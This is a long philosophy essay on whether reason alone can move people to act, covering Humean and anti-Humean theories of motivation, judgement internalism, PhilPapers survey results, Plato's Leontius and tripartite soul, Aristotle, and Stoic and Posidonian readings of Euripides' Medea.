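# Can Reason Alone Move Us to Act? Plato, the Stoics, Spinoza, Hume, Kant and Their Successors

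## The question and the terms it needs

*Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter, 2024) defines practical reason as the general human capacity to settle, by reflection, what to do. Philosophers have disagreed since Plato about how far this capacity can move us to act. Some hold that thinking can by itself give a person a new motive. Others hold that it only finds ways to get what the person already wants, so someone who wanted nothing would never act, however long they thought. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the best-known statement of this second, sceptical view, and Immanuel Kant, a generation later, became its best-known opponent.

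An ordinary case shows where they differ. Ruth drives an old diesel. One evening she reads an article about what diesel exhaust does to children's lungs, and the following week she sells the car. At least three explanations fit what she did. Perhaps what she learned was enough to move her. Perhaps she had always wanted the children on her street to come to no harm, and learned from the article only that her car stood in the way. Or perhaps reading the article gave her a wish she had never had before, and she acted on that wish together with her new belief.

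### Beliefs, desires and reasons

A belief is a state that should match the facts. Ruth believes that her exhaust harms children, and if a better study showed otherwise, she would have cause to drop the belief. A desire, in the broad modern sense, is any state that disposes a person to bring something about. A person with a desire tries to make the world match it, and philosophers call this contrast with belief "direction of fit". The everyday word "desire" suggests craving, or at least liking, but the philosophical sense requires neither. Ruth may be fond of her car and dread the bus, yet she still has a desire to sell the car if something in her disposes her to sell it. PhilPapers' *Desire and motivation*, part of an online index of philosophy, describes this as a fairly technical use of the term. The breadth matters because "every action needs a desire" is much easier to accept once nearly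 anything that moves people counts as a desire.

Suppose Ruth wants cleaner air. She considers driving less, fitting a filter to her car, or selling it, and decides to sell. This is instrumental reasoning, which means working out the means to an end that is already given. Ruth can reason badly about the means. If she wants less exhaust overall, not only on her own street, selling the car to a man two towns away who drives it just as much doesn't help. A friend who pointed this out would correct her reasoning without changing her end.

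A final goal is something a person wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. If asked why she wants cleaner air, Ruth may mention the children, and if asked why she cares about the children, she may have nothing to add. Or she may admit that the neighbours had begun to look at her disapprovingly, in which case the same sale serves a different final goal. Few people doubt that reasoning can make Ruth want to phone a dealer. The serious dispute is over whether it can give her a final goal or take one away.

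Even instrumental reasoning depends on a norm, "Take the means to your ends," which, as Wallace and Kiesewetter point out, binds people whether or not they want to comply with it. Anyone who doubts that there are objective norms therefore has to explain why this one is exempt. Wallace and Kiesewetter also describe a widely discussed reading on which the norm requires Ruth only to be coherent. If she wants cleaner air, believes that only selling her car will bring it, and keeps the car, she is incoherent, but she can fix that either by selling the car or by ceasing to want cleaner air.

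We also need to distinguish two senses of "reason". A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves anyone. A motivating reason is the consideration or state of mind that explains why someone acted. For years before Ruth opened the article, the harm to children was a normative reason to sell her car, but it motivated nobody. Once she has read the article, the same fact may also be a motivating reason. If the journalist had mixed up two engines and Ruth's car was harmless, she would have had a motivating reason to sell but no normative reason based on harm to children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so nothing favours the killing even by his own standard.

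Philosophers also disagree about what motivating reasons are. Donald Davidson, in an influential 1963 paper, identified them with a pair of mental states, a belief and a "pro-attitude" (roughly, a desire). Most philosophers have since moved away from this view, partly because people who deliberate do not usually think about their own minds. Ruth, for example, thinks about lungs. The dispute matters less than it might seem, because even if her reason was the fact about lungs, one can still ask whether that fact would have moved her if she had wanted nothing it was relevant to.

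### Three questions that people run together

Whether reasoning can produce a new motive is a question about how minds work, and finding a desire in Ruth on the day of the sale does not answer it. Many of Hume's opponents accept that ordinary action needs a desire. According to May (2012), in *Moral judgment and motivation*, the crucial question is whether the desire must always come before the belief about what one ought to do. The evidence therefore has to concern the order of events. People's motives tend to change with their moral judgements, which is hard for a simple Humean view to explain. If a second article convinced Ruth that the bus did more harm than her diesel, she would ordinarily lose the urge to sell. A wish to please the neighbours would not follow the evidence so closely. Humeans therefore need a special kind of desire, such as a standing wish to do whatever turns out to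 be right, or some deep and general feature of human psychology that plays the same role.

Philosophers disagree about whether normative reasons depend on desires. Ruth's brother Tom drives the same model, reads the same article and does not care. On a desire-based theory, he has a reason to sell only if selling would serve something he wants or would want. On an objectivist theory, the harm gives him a reason whatever he wants. Some simple cases support the desire-based theory. For example, the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason to go for a man who loves to dance, but not for a man who hates it. Wallace and Kiesewetter reply that desires may matter to some reasons but not all, and that even in the dancing case it is far from obvious that the desire ultimately explains the reason.

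We have not yet considered what will move Tom. One could think that he has an excellent reason to sell but that no argument will get him to do it. Connecting what he has reason to do with what will move him requires a further claim, usually that a normative reason must be something that could move the person through sound deliberation. For philosophers who accept this claim, their view of motives limits the reasons they can ascribe to Tom, while those who reject it can answer the two questions separately.

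Judgement internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it, and judging it wrong some motivation to avoid it. Suppose Tom says it is wrong to keep driving his car but feels no motivation to stop. Internalists will say that he is insincere, does not understand what "wrong" means, or is in some way irrational. Externalists think he may be none of these. The motivation that internalists require may be faint, and Tom's love of the car may outweigh it. In most versions of internalism, depression or weakness of will (acting against one's own judgement of what is best) may also defeat it.

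Philosophers also use "internalism" for the view that reasons depend on motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Motivation*, Stephen Darwall coined the label "judgment internalism" in 1983, along with "existence internalism" for the claim that nothing can be good, or be a reason, unless it can motivate. The two views are easy to confuse. Fake Nous' *Moral Motivation*, a philosophy blog post, sets out an argument it describes as possibly the most popular in ethics. The argument opens with a premise about what people have reason to do, but the post illustrates a later premise about "reasons for action" with the remark that whoever sincerely calls something wrong must have some motivation to avoid it. The opening premise concerns normative reasons and the illustration concerns motives, so the conclusion does not follow without a further premise connecting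 them.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

The argument is popular because a tighter version of it does work. It uses three claims, each of which many people find plausible when they meet it alone:

1. Cognitivism: moral judgements are beliefs, and so can be true or false.
2. Judgement internalism: sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it.
3. The Humean theory of motivation: every action needs a desire, and belief alone never supplies one.

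Suppose Ruth judges that it is right to sell the car. According to cognitivism, her judgement is a belief. According to the Humean theory, that belief does not supply a desire, so any desire she has to sell came from somewhere else and might have been missing. Another woman could then have exactly Ruth's belief but no desire that selling would serve, and so no motivation to sell. But judgement internalism implies that no such woman is possible.

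The contradiction arises only if somebody can make moral judgements. If nobody could, the claims about what such judgements are and what they bring would be vacuously true. The argument also assumes that whatever came from somewhere else might have been missing. A philosopher who thought that every possible agent must want to do right could reject that assumption and block the argument, though that is a strong claim.

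Michael Smith made this clash the subject of his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) explains that philosophers have mostly used the clash to argue against moral realism, the view that some moral judgements are literally true. If internalism and the Humean theory are both true, then moral judgements are not beliefs, and moral realism is false.

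Non-cognitivists accept that result. For them, Ruth's "it's right to sell" expresses an attitude or a plan that already inclines her to sell, so there is no gap between judgement and motive to explain. But if making the judgement just is being set to act, it is hard to describe weakness of will, as when someone thinks she ought to sell but does not intend to, and such cases are common. They can distinguish the attitude from the intention, but Wallace and Kiesewetter note that non-cognitivists may then have no account of how the judgement influences the will.

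Externalists, such as Peter Railton and David Brink, reject internalism. As Finlay (2012) summarises their view in *Metaethics*, a moral judgement motivates a person only if that person has some relevant desire. Externalists must then explain why people like Ruth, who has such a desire, are so much more common than people like Tom, who does not. Brink answers that a desire can be widespread and deeply rooted in human nature without being necessary, so if nearly everyone feels sympathy, nearly everyone will be moved.

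Anti-Humeans such as Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon reject the Humean theory. Some think that the belief moves Ruth directly, others that it produces a desire which then moves her. Finlay mentions a further group for whom a moral judgement is a third kind of state, with features of both belief and desire. Anti-Humeans have difficulty explaining why Tom read the same article and shrugged. They reply that he must differ from Ruth in some other belief, or that a stronger motive outweighed the one his belief gave him. That may be true of Tom, but they could give the same reply whatever the case, which makes it hard to test.

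A philosopher can reject more than one of these claims. Russ Shafer-Landau rejects both internalism and the Humean theory. He holds that moral beliefs can move people to act without the help of a separate desire, but that they sometimes fail to, as when someone is exhausted or depressed.

Smith tries to keep refined versions of all three claims. On his account, to judge that selling is right is to believe that one would want oneself to sell if one were fully rational. The judgement is a belief, so cognitivism stands. Someone who believes this but has no desire to sell is incoherent, so anyone who makes the judgement is motivated in so far as she is rational, which is a conditional form of internalism. And when she acts, a desire is present, as Humeans require. But if believing that she would want to sell if fully rational can bring a rational person to want to sell, then a belief seems to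 have produced a desire. In that case, the Humean theory keeps only its first half, the claim that action requires a desire. Smith's defenders can reply that the belief produces the desire only with the help of a disposition towards coherence. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether that disposition is itself a desire.

Jon Tresan offers a less demanding way to reconcile the three claims. A woman counts as a widow only if her spouse has died, but nothing about her caused the death. Similarly, Tresan suggests, a belief may count as a *moral* belief only when motivation accompanies it, wherever the motivation comes from. But this makes internalism a fact about when people apply a word, so it no longer helps explain why Ruth sold her car.

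### How philosophers divide

In October and November 2020 PhilPapers invited 7,685 philosophers to answer a long list of questions, and 1,785 of them, or 23 per cent, completed the survey. Respondents could accept or lean towards more than one answer, and the percentages leave out those who skipped a question or did not know the issue. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give these figures:

| Question | Answers | Respondents |
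|---|---|---|
| Moral motivation | internalism 41.0%, externalism 39.3% | 1,429 |
| Moral judgement | cognitivism 69.3%, non-cognitivism 20.7% | 1,636 |
| Practical reason | Aristotelian 38.7%, Humean 30.6%, Kantian 18.9% | 888 |

Roughly, Humeans about practical reason hold that reason cannot criticise a person's individual ends, Kantians hold that reason itself ultimately requires us to choose as the moral law directs, and Aristotelians hold that practical reason is guided by what is good.

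The near-tie on moral motivation is real but not very stable. On the page for that question, PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*, another 11.7 per cent are undecided and 6.3 per cent find the question too unclear to answer. When the organisers reweighted the sample for gender and specialism, internalism's lead grew from about one point to about four. Among the leading departments that allow a comparison with an earlier survey, it went the other way: internalism led by 34.9 to 29.8 per cent in 2009 and trailed by 29.6 to 33.2 in 2020. (These figures are lower because they count everybody, including people who skipped the question.)

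A survey like this can show which positions have current support among philosophers who publish in English, most of them trained in the analytic tradition. It is not evidence that Aristotle was right. It is also of limited use for the present question, because the PhilPapers survey had no question on the Humean theory of motivation, and it offered "Humean" as an answer on practical reason without defining it. A respondent who thinks that Tom has no reason to sell his car may well have ticked the same box as one who thinks only that no argument could make Tom want to sell it.

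## Plato's Leontius and a reason with desires of its own

Plato approached the question through people who want to do something and, at the same time, want not to. The main speaker in his dialogue the *Republic* (Paul Shorey's translation, 1930) is his teacher Socrates, who in Book IV tells a story about a man called Leontius. Leontius was walking up to Athens from the port, along the outside of the north wall, when he noticed corpses lying at the place of execution. He wanted to look at them, and the wish disgusted him. For a while he resisted and covered his head. Then the desire overpowered him, and he ran up to the bodies with his eyes wide open and shouted at his eyes: "There, ye wretches, take your fill of the fine spectacle!"

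Leontius learned nothing between covering his head and running forward, so new information cannot explain what he did. Socrates tells the story to show that anger can conflict with bodily desire and must therefore be different from it. He does not mention reason in the story. To show that reason also differs from desire, he uses a simpler case, a thirsty man who will not drink.

### From a thirsty man to three parts

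Socrates wants to know whether people learn with one part of the soul, get angry with another and crave food or sex with a third, or do each of these with the whole of it. ("Soul" here means whatever it is in people that thinks, feels and wants.) He argues in steps:

1. The same thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing.
2. Wanting something and rejecting it are opposites.
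3. Thirsty people sometimes want to drink and yet refuse to.
4. So something in them pulls them towards the drink, and something else holds them back.

A man who stands still while moving his hands is no exception to step 1, because one part of him is at rest while another moves. Similarly, an archer pushes the bow with one hand and pulls it with the other. Socrates then says that what holds the thirsty man back comes from calculation, while what pulls him toward drink comes from feelings and illnesses. He never says why the man refuses to drink. In his notes, Shorey suggests the example of King David, who would not drink water that his soldiers had risked their lives to fetch.

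Socrates also insists that thirst is a desire for drink, not for hot drink, a lot of drink, or good drink. Step 3 depends on this, because the argument needs a desire that remains after a man has worked out that he shouldn't drink. If thirst were a desire for good drink, he would stop wanting the water once he worked out that it was bad, and he would no longer be in conflict.

Step 4 is the weak one. Water can attract a man because it is wet and repel him because it is foul, but both of these are features of the water rather than parts of the man. Singpurwalla's *The Tripartite Theory of Motivation in Plato's Republic* gives the argument a better basis. She thinks Socrates is separating impulses that simply strike people from desires that rest on their assessment of those impulses, rather than pointing to the ordinary fact that people want several things they cannot have together. An impulse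 sometimes fades when the assessment goes against it and sometimes persists. That is a good reason to think that motives have more than one origin, but this is a psychological claim that the logical principle in step 1 does not prove.

So far there are two parts, reason and appetite. The story of Leontius introduces a third, which translators call "spirit", the source of anger, shame and pride. His disgust at his own wish shows that spirit is not appetite. Glaucon, who is talking with Socrates, argues that it is not reason either, because small children are full of rage from birth, although most of them come to reason late and some never do. Socrates agrees, and recalls Homer's Odysseus, who comes home to find his maids flirting with his enemies. Odysseus wants to punish them at once, but rebukes his own heart because he has worked out that it is better to wait.

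### Can a person know better and do worse?

Leontius looks like a clear case of weakness of will. Yet in Plato's *Protagoras* (W. R. M. Lamb's translation, 1924), which scholars usually date before the *Republic*, Socrates argues that weakness of will never happens. He says most people think of knowledge as a slave that anger, pleasure or fear can drag about, but he holds that nobody who knows what is good and what is bad will act against that knowledge.

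Socrates' opponents say that a man may do what he knows to be bad because pleasure overcomes him. Socrates gets them to admit that they call an act bad only because it leads to pain or prevents some greater pleasure, so for them "pleasant" and "good" are two names for one thing. If we swap the names, they are saying that the man does what he knows to be bad because the good overcomes him, which sounds absurd. It can only mean that he accepted a large evil in exchange for a small good, and that is a mistake in measuring. Pleasures close at hand look bigger than distant ones, as nearby objects do, and people need an art of measurement to correct for this. Plato has Socrates conclude that what people call being overcome by pleasure is ignorance.

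The argument works only if people want things exactly as much as they think them good. Otherwise a man could correctly judge that a third bottle would bring him more pain than pleasure and open it anyway. The argument also gives reason a smaller role than it seems to. In this dialogue people always act on their knowledge, but they all already seek pleasure and knowledge only shows them how to get the most of it, so a Humean could accept nearly all of the account.

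Bobonich, in *Agency in Plato's Republic*, argues that Plato changed his mind about weakness of will. Gabriela Carone thinks that the *Republic* still denies that real weakness of will occurs. On her view, a powerful desire first changes a person's judgement, so that Leontius briefly thinks it best to look, acts on this, and regrets it afterwards. Bobonich finds two pieces of evidence against this in the text. First, the word that Leontius shouts at his eyes ("wretches" in Shorey) is the literal opposite of the Greek for "happy". Judging what makes for happiness is the job of reason, so reason must still have opposed looking as he ran. Second, if reason had sided with appetite even briefly while spirit still objected, reason and spirit would have disagreed. That would have proved them distinct, and Plato would not have needed the examples of the children and Odysseus.

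The point about proof assumes that Plato noticed what his own story would show, which is a lot to assume about an anecdote. The next sentence of the *Republic* seems to me stronger evidence, because there Socrates says that "on many other occasions" desires force a man to act contrary to his reason.

 The word "other" puts Leontius among such men.

Bobonich also thinks that in Plato the strongest desire always wins, whichever part of the soul it comes from. He admits that this is troubling, because a person whose desires simply compete until the strongest wins does not seem to choose anything. It also raises a problem for his own argument, since he defines weak-willed people as acting without compulsion. If the desire simply forced Leontius to look, he was helpless rather than weak-willed.

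### What reason wants

If reason can lose a contest of desires, it must have desires of its own. In Book IX of the *Republic*, Plato says outright that each part of the soul has its own pleasure and its own desires, and that each can govern a life. Appetite desires food, drink and sex, and also money, the chief means of getting them. Spirit desires victory and a good name. Reason, the part with which people learn, always strives for the truth and cares least of the three about wealth and reputation.

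In *Plato and Tripartition of Soul*, Singpurwalla describes each part of the soul as a capacity joined to something it loves. Spirit is the capacity to get angry and fight, joined to a love of victory, and reason is the capacity to calculate, joined to a love of truth. Singpurwalla contrasts Plato's view, in which every part, including reason, can set ends, with the Humean picture, in which desires set the ends and beliefs show how to reach them.

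It is not obvious how a love of truth could stop a thirsty man from drinking. Singpurwalla answers that someone who loves truth loves all of it, including the truth about how to live, and will want to live by what they find. The last step does not follow, since a scholar could be passionately curious about the good life and make no effort to lead one. Bobonich avoids this gap by giving reason a further aim from the start, the good of the whole soul. Book IV supports him, since Socrates says there that reason looks out for all three parts.

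Plato also thinks that argument can show which of these ends is best. The lover of money, the lover of honour and the philosopher will each praise their own life as the most pleasant. Socrates proposes to judge between them by experience, intelligence and discussion, and the philosopher wins on each count. He argues that philosophers have known the pleasures of appetite since childhood, and that honour comes to anyone who succeeds at anything, but that only philosophers know the pleasure of understanding. The contest is unfair, because a philosopher who never cared much for money has not felt what a miser feels, and philosophers were always going to win a test of discussion. Still, Plato is trying to criticise a person's final goals by reasoning, which Humeans about practical reason say nobody can do.

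### How reason rules

Reason's desires are not always the strongest, so it needs help, and its natural ally is spirit. A noble man who believes he is in the wrong does not get angry even when the person he wronged makes him go cold and hungry. If he believes he has been wronged, his anger boils until reason calls it back, as a shepherd calls a dog. Many scholars explain the alliance by upbringing: people absorb their society's standards of honour, and a good education makes those standards agree with reason. Singpurwalla, in *Why Spirit Is the Natural Ally of Reason*, replies that Socrates calls the alliance natural and says a bad upbringing can spoil it, not that a good one creates it. Nothing suggests that Leontius had any special schooling, yet he was furious with himself. She thinks people's pride makes them want to live up to their own reasoned view of how to behave.

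Early training matters too, chiefly because it leaves people with fewer unruly desires to fight. For the desires that remain, Plato prefers persuasion to force. He criticises the oligarch, a man who lives for money, for holding down his bad desires through fear for his property instead of persuading them. Charles Kahn objects that the oligarch never tries persuasion, so the passage cannot show that appetites respond to it. Bobonich answers that Plato would have no reason to blame the oligarch for failing to do something impossible. In Bobonich's modest example of how persuasion might work, reason redirects hunger without replacing it. Someone about to eat a piece of bread learns that it has gone bad and no longer wants it, though they are as hungry as before.

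Plato's *Phaedrus* (Harold North Fowler's translation, 1914) represents the three parts of the soul as a charioteer and two horses. The white horse needs no whip and obeys the spoken word. The black one is deaf and hardly obeys even the whip. When the charioteer sees a beautiful boy, the black horse drags the chariot forward. The charioteer and the white horse resist at first, then agree to go, which is much what Carone says happens in weakness of will. On a later attempt the black horse drags them along while they are still refusing, as Bobonich says happened to Leontius. The chariot stops because the sight of the boy's face reminds the charioteer of true beauty, and he falls back in awe, pulling the reins so hard that both horses go down on their haunches. Reason is moved here by what it loves rather than by calculation, and it overcomes the black horse by violence.

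### Little people, and the smoker's plan

Singpurwalla sets out the objections to reading the soul's three parts as small people inside a larger one, as Plato's talk of allies and persuasion suggests. If the parts exist to explain inner conflict, and each has its own aims, plans and desires, then each could suffer inner conflict and would need parts of its own, and so on without end. It is also hard to see why the three make up one person, or which of them that person is. She suggests that the parts are different sources of judgement. In Book X, a stick in water still looks bent to someone who has measured it and knows it is straight. Likewise, she says, people form some judgements of value by reasoning and others from how things strike them, and both kinds can move them to act. The Stoics later dropped the division.

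Singpurwalla's suggestion avoids treating the parts of the soul as little people, but it raises another problem. Bobonich, criticising similar readings, points out that if the lower parts believed every appearance, Greek soldiers who saw a distant Persian army would take the enemy for ants and stop being afraid. Singpurwalla can reply that these parts also respond to reason, but the cleverer this makes them, the more they look like little people again.

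Hendrik Lorenz, whose view Bobonich reports in detail, denies that appetite can reason about means at all. Plato calls appetite "unreasoning", and never says explicitly that appetite itself sees money as a means. Suppose a man has decided to give up smoking and then feels an urge to go to the shop. Lorenz says that the man's appetite wants only to smoke, and draws on a stored picture of walking to the shop, buying a packet and lighting up. Bobonich asks why, in that case, the man stays at home when he knows the shop is shut, and why he doesn't set off for an airport across the country if he remembers buying cigarettes there. These are good questions, and anyone who has tried to break a habit knows that a craving can be inventive.

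If Bobonich is right, Plato's appetite can find means to given ends, which is the only job a strict Humean leaves to reason. Something else must then set reason apart from appetite, and Bobonich thinks it is the ability to use concepts that do not come from the senses, together with a love of what those concepts reveal.

### Does Plato grant Hume's point?

A Humean may say that Plato has conceded that reason alone does not move us. The thirsty man refuses to drink because he thinks the water will harm him and he cares about his own good, and that concern is a desire in the broad modern sense of the word. On that description the conflict is between two desires rather than between reason and appetite, which is close to what Hume himself would say about the supposed combat of reason and passion.

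Plato accepts that nobody acts without wanting something, but he denies that all wants come from outside reason. For him, a concern for the good is part of reason itself, so a person without it lacks reason rather than merely having unusual tastes. Glaucon says some people lack reason all their lives. This concern is so general that we have to work out by thinking what is good. A man who comes to see that honour is worth less than he supposed may therefore give up the goal he had organised his life around.

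Humeans can answer the point about generality, because a concern for whatever is good resembles the standing wish to do whatever turns out to be right, which some of them already allow. The claim that this concern belongs to reason is harder to answer, but it may be only a matter of definition. If Tom, who read about diesel exhaust and shrugged, were brilliant at argument and indifferent to the good, Plato would deny that he has reason in the full sense, while a Humean would say that he has plenty of reason but lacks a desire. The thirsty man and Leontius cannot settle this, because both already care about their own good. A better test would be someone who came to care through thinking alone. On Bobonich's reading, Plato believed that this happens, though he gives no example of it as vivid as Leontius. Bobonich's Plato thinks the higher capacities of most souls lie dormant until the right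 mathematical education wakes them.

### Aristotle's answer

Plato's pupil Aristotle gave desire a larger place. He writes in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, "Intellect itself, however, moves nothing"; only thought that aims at an end moves us to act. Choice comes from desire together with reasoning about how to reach an end, so it requires both intellect and a settled character.

In *De Anima*, Aristotle argues that desire is the single source of movement. If thought and desire were two separate sources, they would have to move people through something they had in common. Thought never moves anyone without desire, whereas desire can move people against their calculations. Practical thinking also starts from the object of desire. A person works back from the end to the nearest step they can take, and the action begins there. The simplest case, in *De Motu Animalium*, chapter 7, is thirst: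 "I want to drink, says appetite; this is drink, says sense", and the creature drinks at once.

This sounds like Hume, but Aristotle counts wish as a kind of desire, and people who act on their calculations are also acting on a wish. As Singpurwalla notes, he places wish in the rational part of the soul. He therefore agrees with Plato that reason has a desire of its own, though his formula leaves open whether reasoning can produce a new wish or only serve the ones a person already has. He is clearer about bad wishes. Practical thinking is good only when its truth agrees with right desire, and right desire depends on character. A man whose character makes him want the wrong thing can work out correctly how to get it, down to the first step, and still act badly.

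## Medea as read by the Stoics and by Spinoza

In Euripides' tragedy *Medea* (431 BC), Medea has given up her family and her country for Jason, who has left her for a king's daughter. She takes revenge by killing their two sons. Shortly before she does it, in lines 1078–80, she says that she understands the evil she is about to do, but that her *thumos* is stronger than her *bouleumata*. *Thumos* is a Greek word for anger, and Plato's word for the part of the soul that translators call "spirit". *Bouleumata* are counsels or plans.

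Philosophers have usually taken the counsels to be Medea's better judgement. That makes her a clearer case than Leontius, because she states the judgement she is acting against. Some classicists think the word refers to her plans for the murder, and that the line means her anger is in charge of those plans. Even on that reading, she says that she understands the evil, which is enough to raise the philosophical problem.

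Galen, a physician and philosopher of the second century AD who sided with Plato, used Medea to illustrate passion defeating reason. The Stoics liked her too, even though Chrysippus, the third head of the school Zeno of Citium had founded in Athens around 300 BC, denied that reason has any rival in the soul. Martha Nussbaum's *Poetry and the Passions* repeats an ancient report that Chrysippus copied out nearly the whole play in one of his treatises. Little of what he wrote about these lines survives, but we have enough of his general theory to reconstruct how he must have read them.

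### Impression, assent, impulse

Chrysippus thought that adults act through impression, assent and impulse. An impression is how things strike someone, as when it strikes Medea that Jason has wronged her. She can accept this impression, reject it or leave the matter open. Accepting it, which the Stoics call assent, gives her a belief. Other impressions concern what to do, for example that it would be fitting to punish him. Assenting to one of these is an impulse, and she will normally act on it unless something prevents her or she changes her mind.

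Richard Sorabji, in *The Emotions as Value Judgements in Chrysippus*, cites a Stoic formula that only an impression of what is fitting can stir an impulse. Chrysippus himself described human impulse as reason ordering a person to act. Few views are further from the Humean theory of motivation. Many of Hume's later opponents say that a belief can produce a desire, but Chrysippus held that accepting the right kind of belief is itself the desire.

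Sorabji finds this hard to believe. People can judge that a punishment would serve a man right and have no wish to see it happen. They can also want something illicit because it is exciting, without thinking it fitting. The Stoics can reply that untrained people assent too quickly to notice, so the man with the illicit wish has told himself that it's all right, just this once. The person who thinks a punishment deserved but doesn't want it is harder for them to explain. Chrysippus would have to say that she accepts only that somebody should do the punishing, not that it is fitting for her to do anything. The distinction is fair, but it is then hard to tell which judgements move people to act without first checking whether the person acted.

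### What a passion consists of

The Stoics kept the word "passion" for impulses that are mistaken and excessive, and they sorted all of them under four heads. Chrysippus analysed each one as a pair of judgements:

| Passion | Judgement about the situation | Judgement about the reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | something bad is present | it is fitting to sink inwardly |
| Pleasure | something good is present | it is fitting to swell inwardly |
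| Fear | something bad is coming | it is fitting to avoid it |
| Appetite | something good is coming | it is fitting to reach for it |

People feel the sinking and swelling as movements in the chest. Zeno had held that distress is the sinking itself, which follows a judgement. Chrysippus held that the passion is the judgement, and that the sinking accompanies it.

Anger counts as an appetite because it aims at the supposed good of revenge. Medea's anger therefore consists of two judgements, that revenge on Jason would be good and that it is fitting to take it. If she gave up either one, she would no longer be angry.

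The Stoics thought Medea should give up both judgements. They held that only good character is good and only bad character is bad, and that everything else, including a husband's loyalty, is at most worth preferring. Cleanthes, who led the school before Chrysippus, tried to console people by telling them this. Cicero complained that only someone already wise could take it in, and the wise need no consoling. Chrysippus instead tried to change people's judgement about how they should react. This was also the better approach when a person's situation really was bad. Socrates once distressed the young Alcibiades by showing him how little virtue he had. By Stoic standards, Alcibiades was right that his situation was bad, but wrong to think that misery was the fitting response, when he could have resolved to improve.

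The Stoics held that a perfectly wise person would still have feelings of a kind, namely joy, caution, and a wish for other people's good, all resting on true judgements. Such a person would have no counterpart to distress. It is unclear whether the Stoics thought anyone like this had ever lived.

### How anger can win with nothing to fight

If Medea's anger is one of her own judgements, it is not obvious how it could be stronger than her knowledge. The Stoics had a couple of answers.

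Plutarch, a Platonist hostile to the Stoics, reports one Stoic's view in a passage that Sorabji translates in *Emotional Conflict and the Divided Self*. Reason is a single thing that turns back and forth too fast for anyone to notice, and its changes are as violent and short-lived as children's fights. On this account Medea judges that killing the boys is evil, then that revenge is fitting, then that it's evil again, and she kills them while she judges revenge fitting. This suits the play rather well, because in the speech that leads up to these lines she gives up her plan and then returns to it. It suits Leontius badly, because he curses his eyes while he lets them look. Medea's lines are also a difficulty, because she admits the evil and her defeat in a single sentence.

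Sorabji thinks the Stoics did not need to posit such rapid changes. They did so because they accepted Plato's principle that one thing cannot be in opposite states at once. An ancient essay wrongly attributed to Plutarch points out that the principle holds for activities but not for capacities. Nobody can push and pull the same spot at the same moment, but an arm can be ready to do both. If wanting is more like readiness, one undivided mind can want both to kill and not to kill. Plato's logical proof that the soul has parts would then fail.

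The other answer compares passion to running. In words that Galen quotes, Chrysippus says that people in the grip of a passion are carried away like runners at full stretch, who are not in control of their movement. A sprinter can't stop at will as a walker can, though nobody is pushing her. In the same way, Medea's anger can overrun her counsels even though it is nothing but her own mind at work.

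One could object that a sprinter's weight, not a decision, carries her on, so the comparison brings back the foreign force that Chrysippus wanted to get rid of. He could have replied that the mind can have momentum of its own, because the Stoics thought it was a physical thing, a kind of breath seated in the heart.

### Seneca on how anger grows

Chrysippus described passion both as false judgement and as disobedience to one's own reason. In *Seneca's Defence: Third Movements as Harmonizing Chrysippus and Zeno*, Sorabji argues that these descriptions do not fit together. Agamemnon wrongly believed it was right to sacrifice his daughter so that the Greek fleet could sail to Troy. Medea killed her children knowing it was wrong. If passion is false judgement, both acted from passion, but if it is disobedience to reason, only Medea did.

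Seneca's *To Novatus on Anger*, from the first century AD, describes anger as growing in three stages. The first is an involuntary shock, which Seneca compares to shivering under cold water or feeling dizzy at the edge of a precipice. The knees of brave soldiers tremble before a battle, and people bristle at a villain on the stage. Even a wise person has these reactions, and they are not yet anger. Next, the mind accepts that it has been wronged and that revenge is right, though it can still reconsider. Finally, it wants revenge "whether or no" and has stopped asking whether revenge is right.

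Seneca's purpose is practical. He writes of anger that "if it arises against our will, it will never succumb to reason". If the shock is not anger, then before she becomes angry a person can notice her racing heart, tell herself that it is only a shock, and ask whether she has really been harmed.

Medea fits this only in part. Seneca's angry man no longer asks whether revenge is right, whereas she has concluded that it is wrong and goes ahead anyway. Epictetus, a Stoic teacher of the next generation, said more bluntly that she was deceived in thinking that gratifying her anger would do her more good than sparing her children. He thought she would stop if someone showed her this clearly. On his reading, she knows that her act will bring evils but not that they outweigh the benefit of revenge. This is close to what Socrates says in the *Protagoras*, and it reconciles her case with the theory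 by taking her to know less than her words suggest.

### Posidonius brings back the horses

The most searching critic of Chrysippus was another Stoic, Posidonius (135–51 BC), who thought the school had been wrong to give up Plato's charioteer and horses. His books are lost, and most of the evidence for his objections comes from Galen, whom some modern scholars distrust because he wanted to discredit Chrysippus. Sorabji, in *Posidonius on the Irrational Forces in Emotion: Galen's Report*, defends Galen as a polemicist who usually has some basis in the text he is attacking. The objections are worth answering even if Posidonius did not make them.

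Several objections concern passions that seem to occur without judgements. Chrysippus denied that animals have reason and thought that children acquire it only at fourteen, so he had to deny that animals and younger children have passions. Sorabji's *Posidonius: Judgements Not Necessary for Emotion* quotes Galen's remark that Posidonius was ashamed to agree. Cocks and quails fight when there is nothing to win except the fight, and small children kick and bite to come out on top. Seneca answered that animals have impressions but never assent to them, and cited as evidence how suddenly their frenzied bellowing can give way to quiet feeding. This is weak evidence, because a toddler's tantrum can end just as suddenly, and that doesn't show that the child wasn't angry.

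The musician Damon came upon some drunken young men who were behaving wildly while a woman played the pipes in the Phrygian mode, a scale the Greeks thought exciting. He told her to change to the Dorian, and they calmed down at once, though nobody had given them a reason to revise their beliefs. In *Seneca's Defence: First Movements as Answering Posidonius*, Sorabji points out that Seneca discusses animals, music and unwilled tears, all Posidonius' examples, without mentioning him. Seneca replies that music and tears involve only the preliminary shock.

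This fails for the young men by Seneca's own standard. He says that anger must rush out into action and never does so without the mind's consent, and these men were already acting frantically. He would have to say that they had assented to something, though drunk, and that the new tune led them to withdraw their assent. But then a tune can change a judgement without offering any reason for the change, which is more or less what Posidonius claimed.

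Plutarch complained that the Stoics merely give new names to tears and trembling. The complaint would be fair if they had no independent way to tell a shock from a passion. Seneca offers a test for anger and fear, which is whether the mind has set out to attack or escape. He has no test as clear for grief, which need not aim at doing anything.

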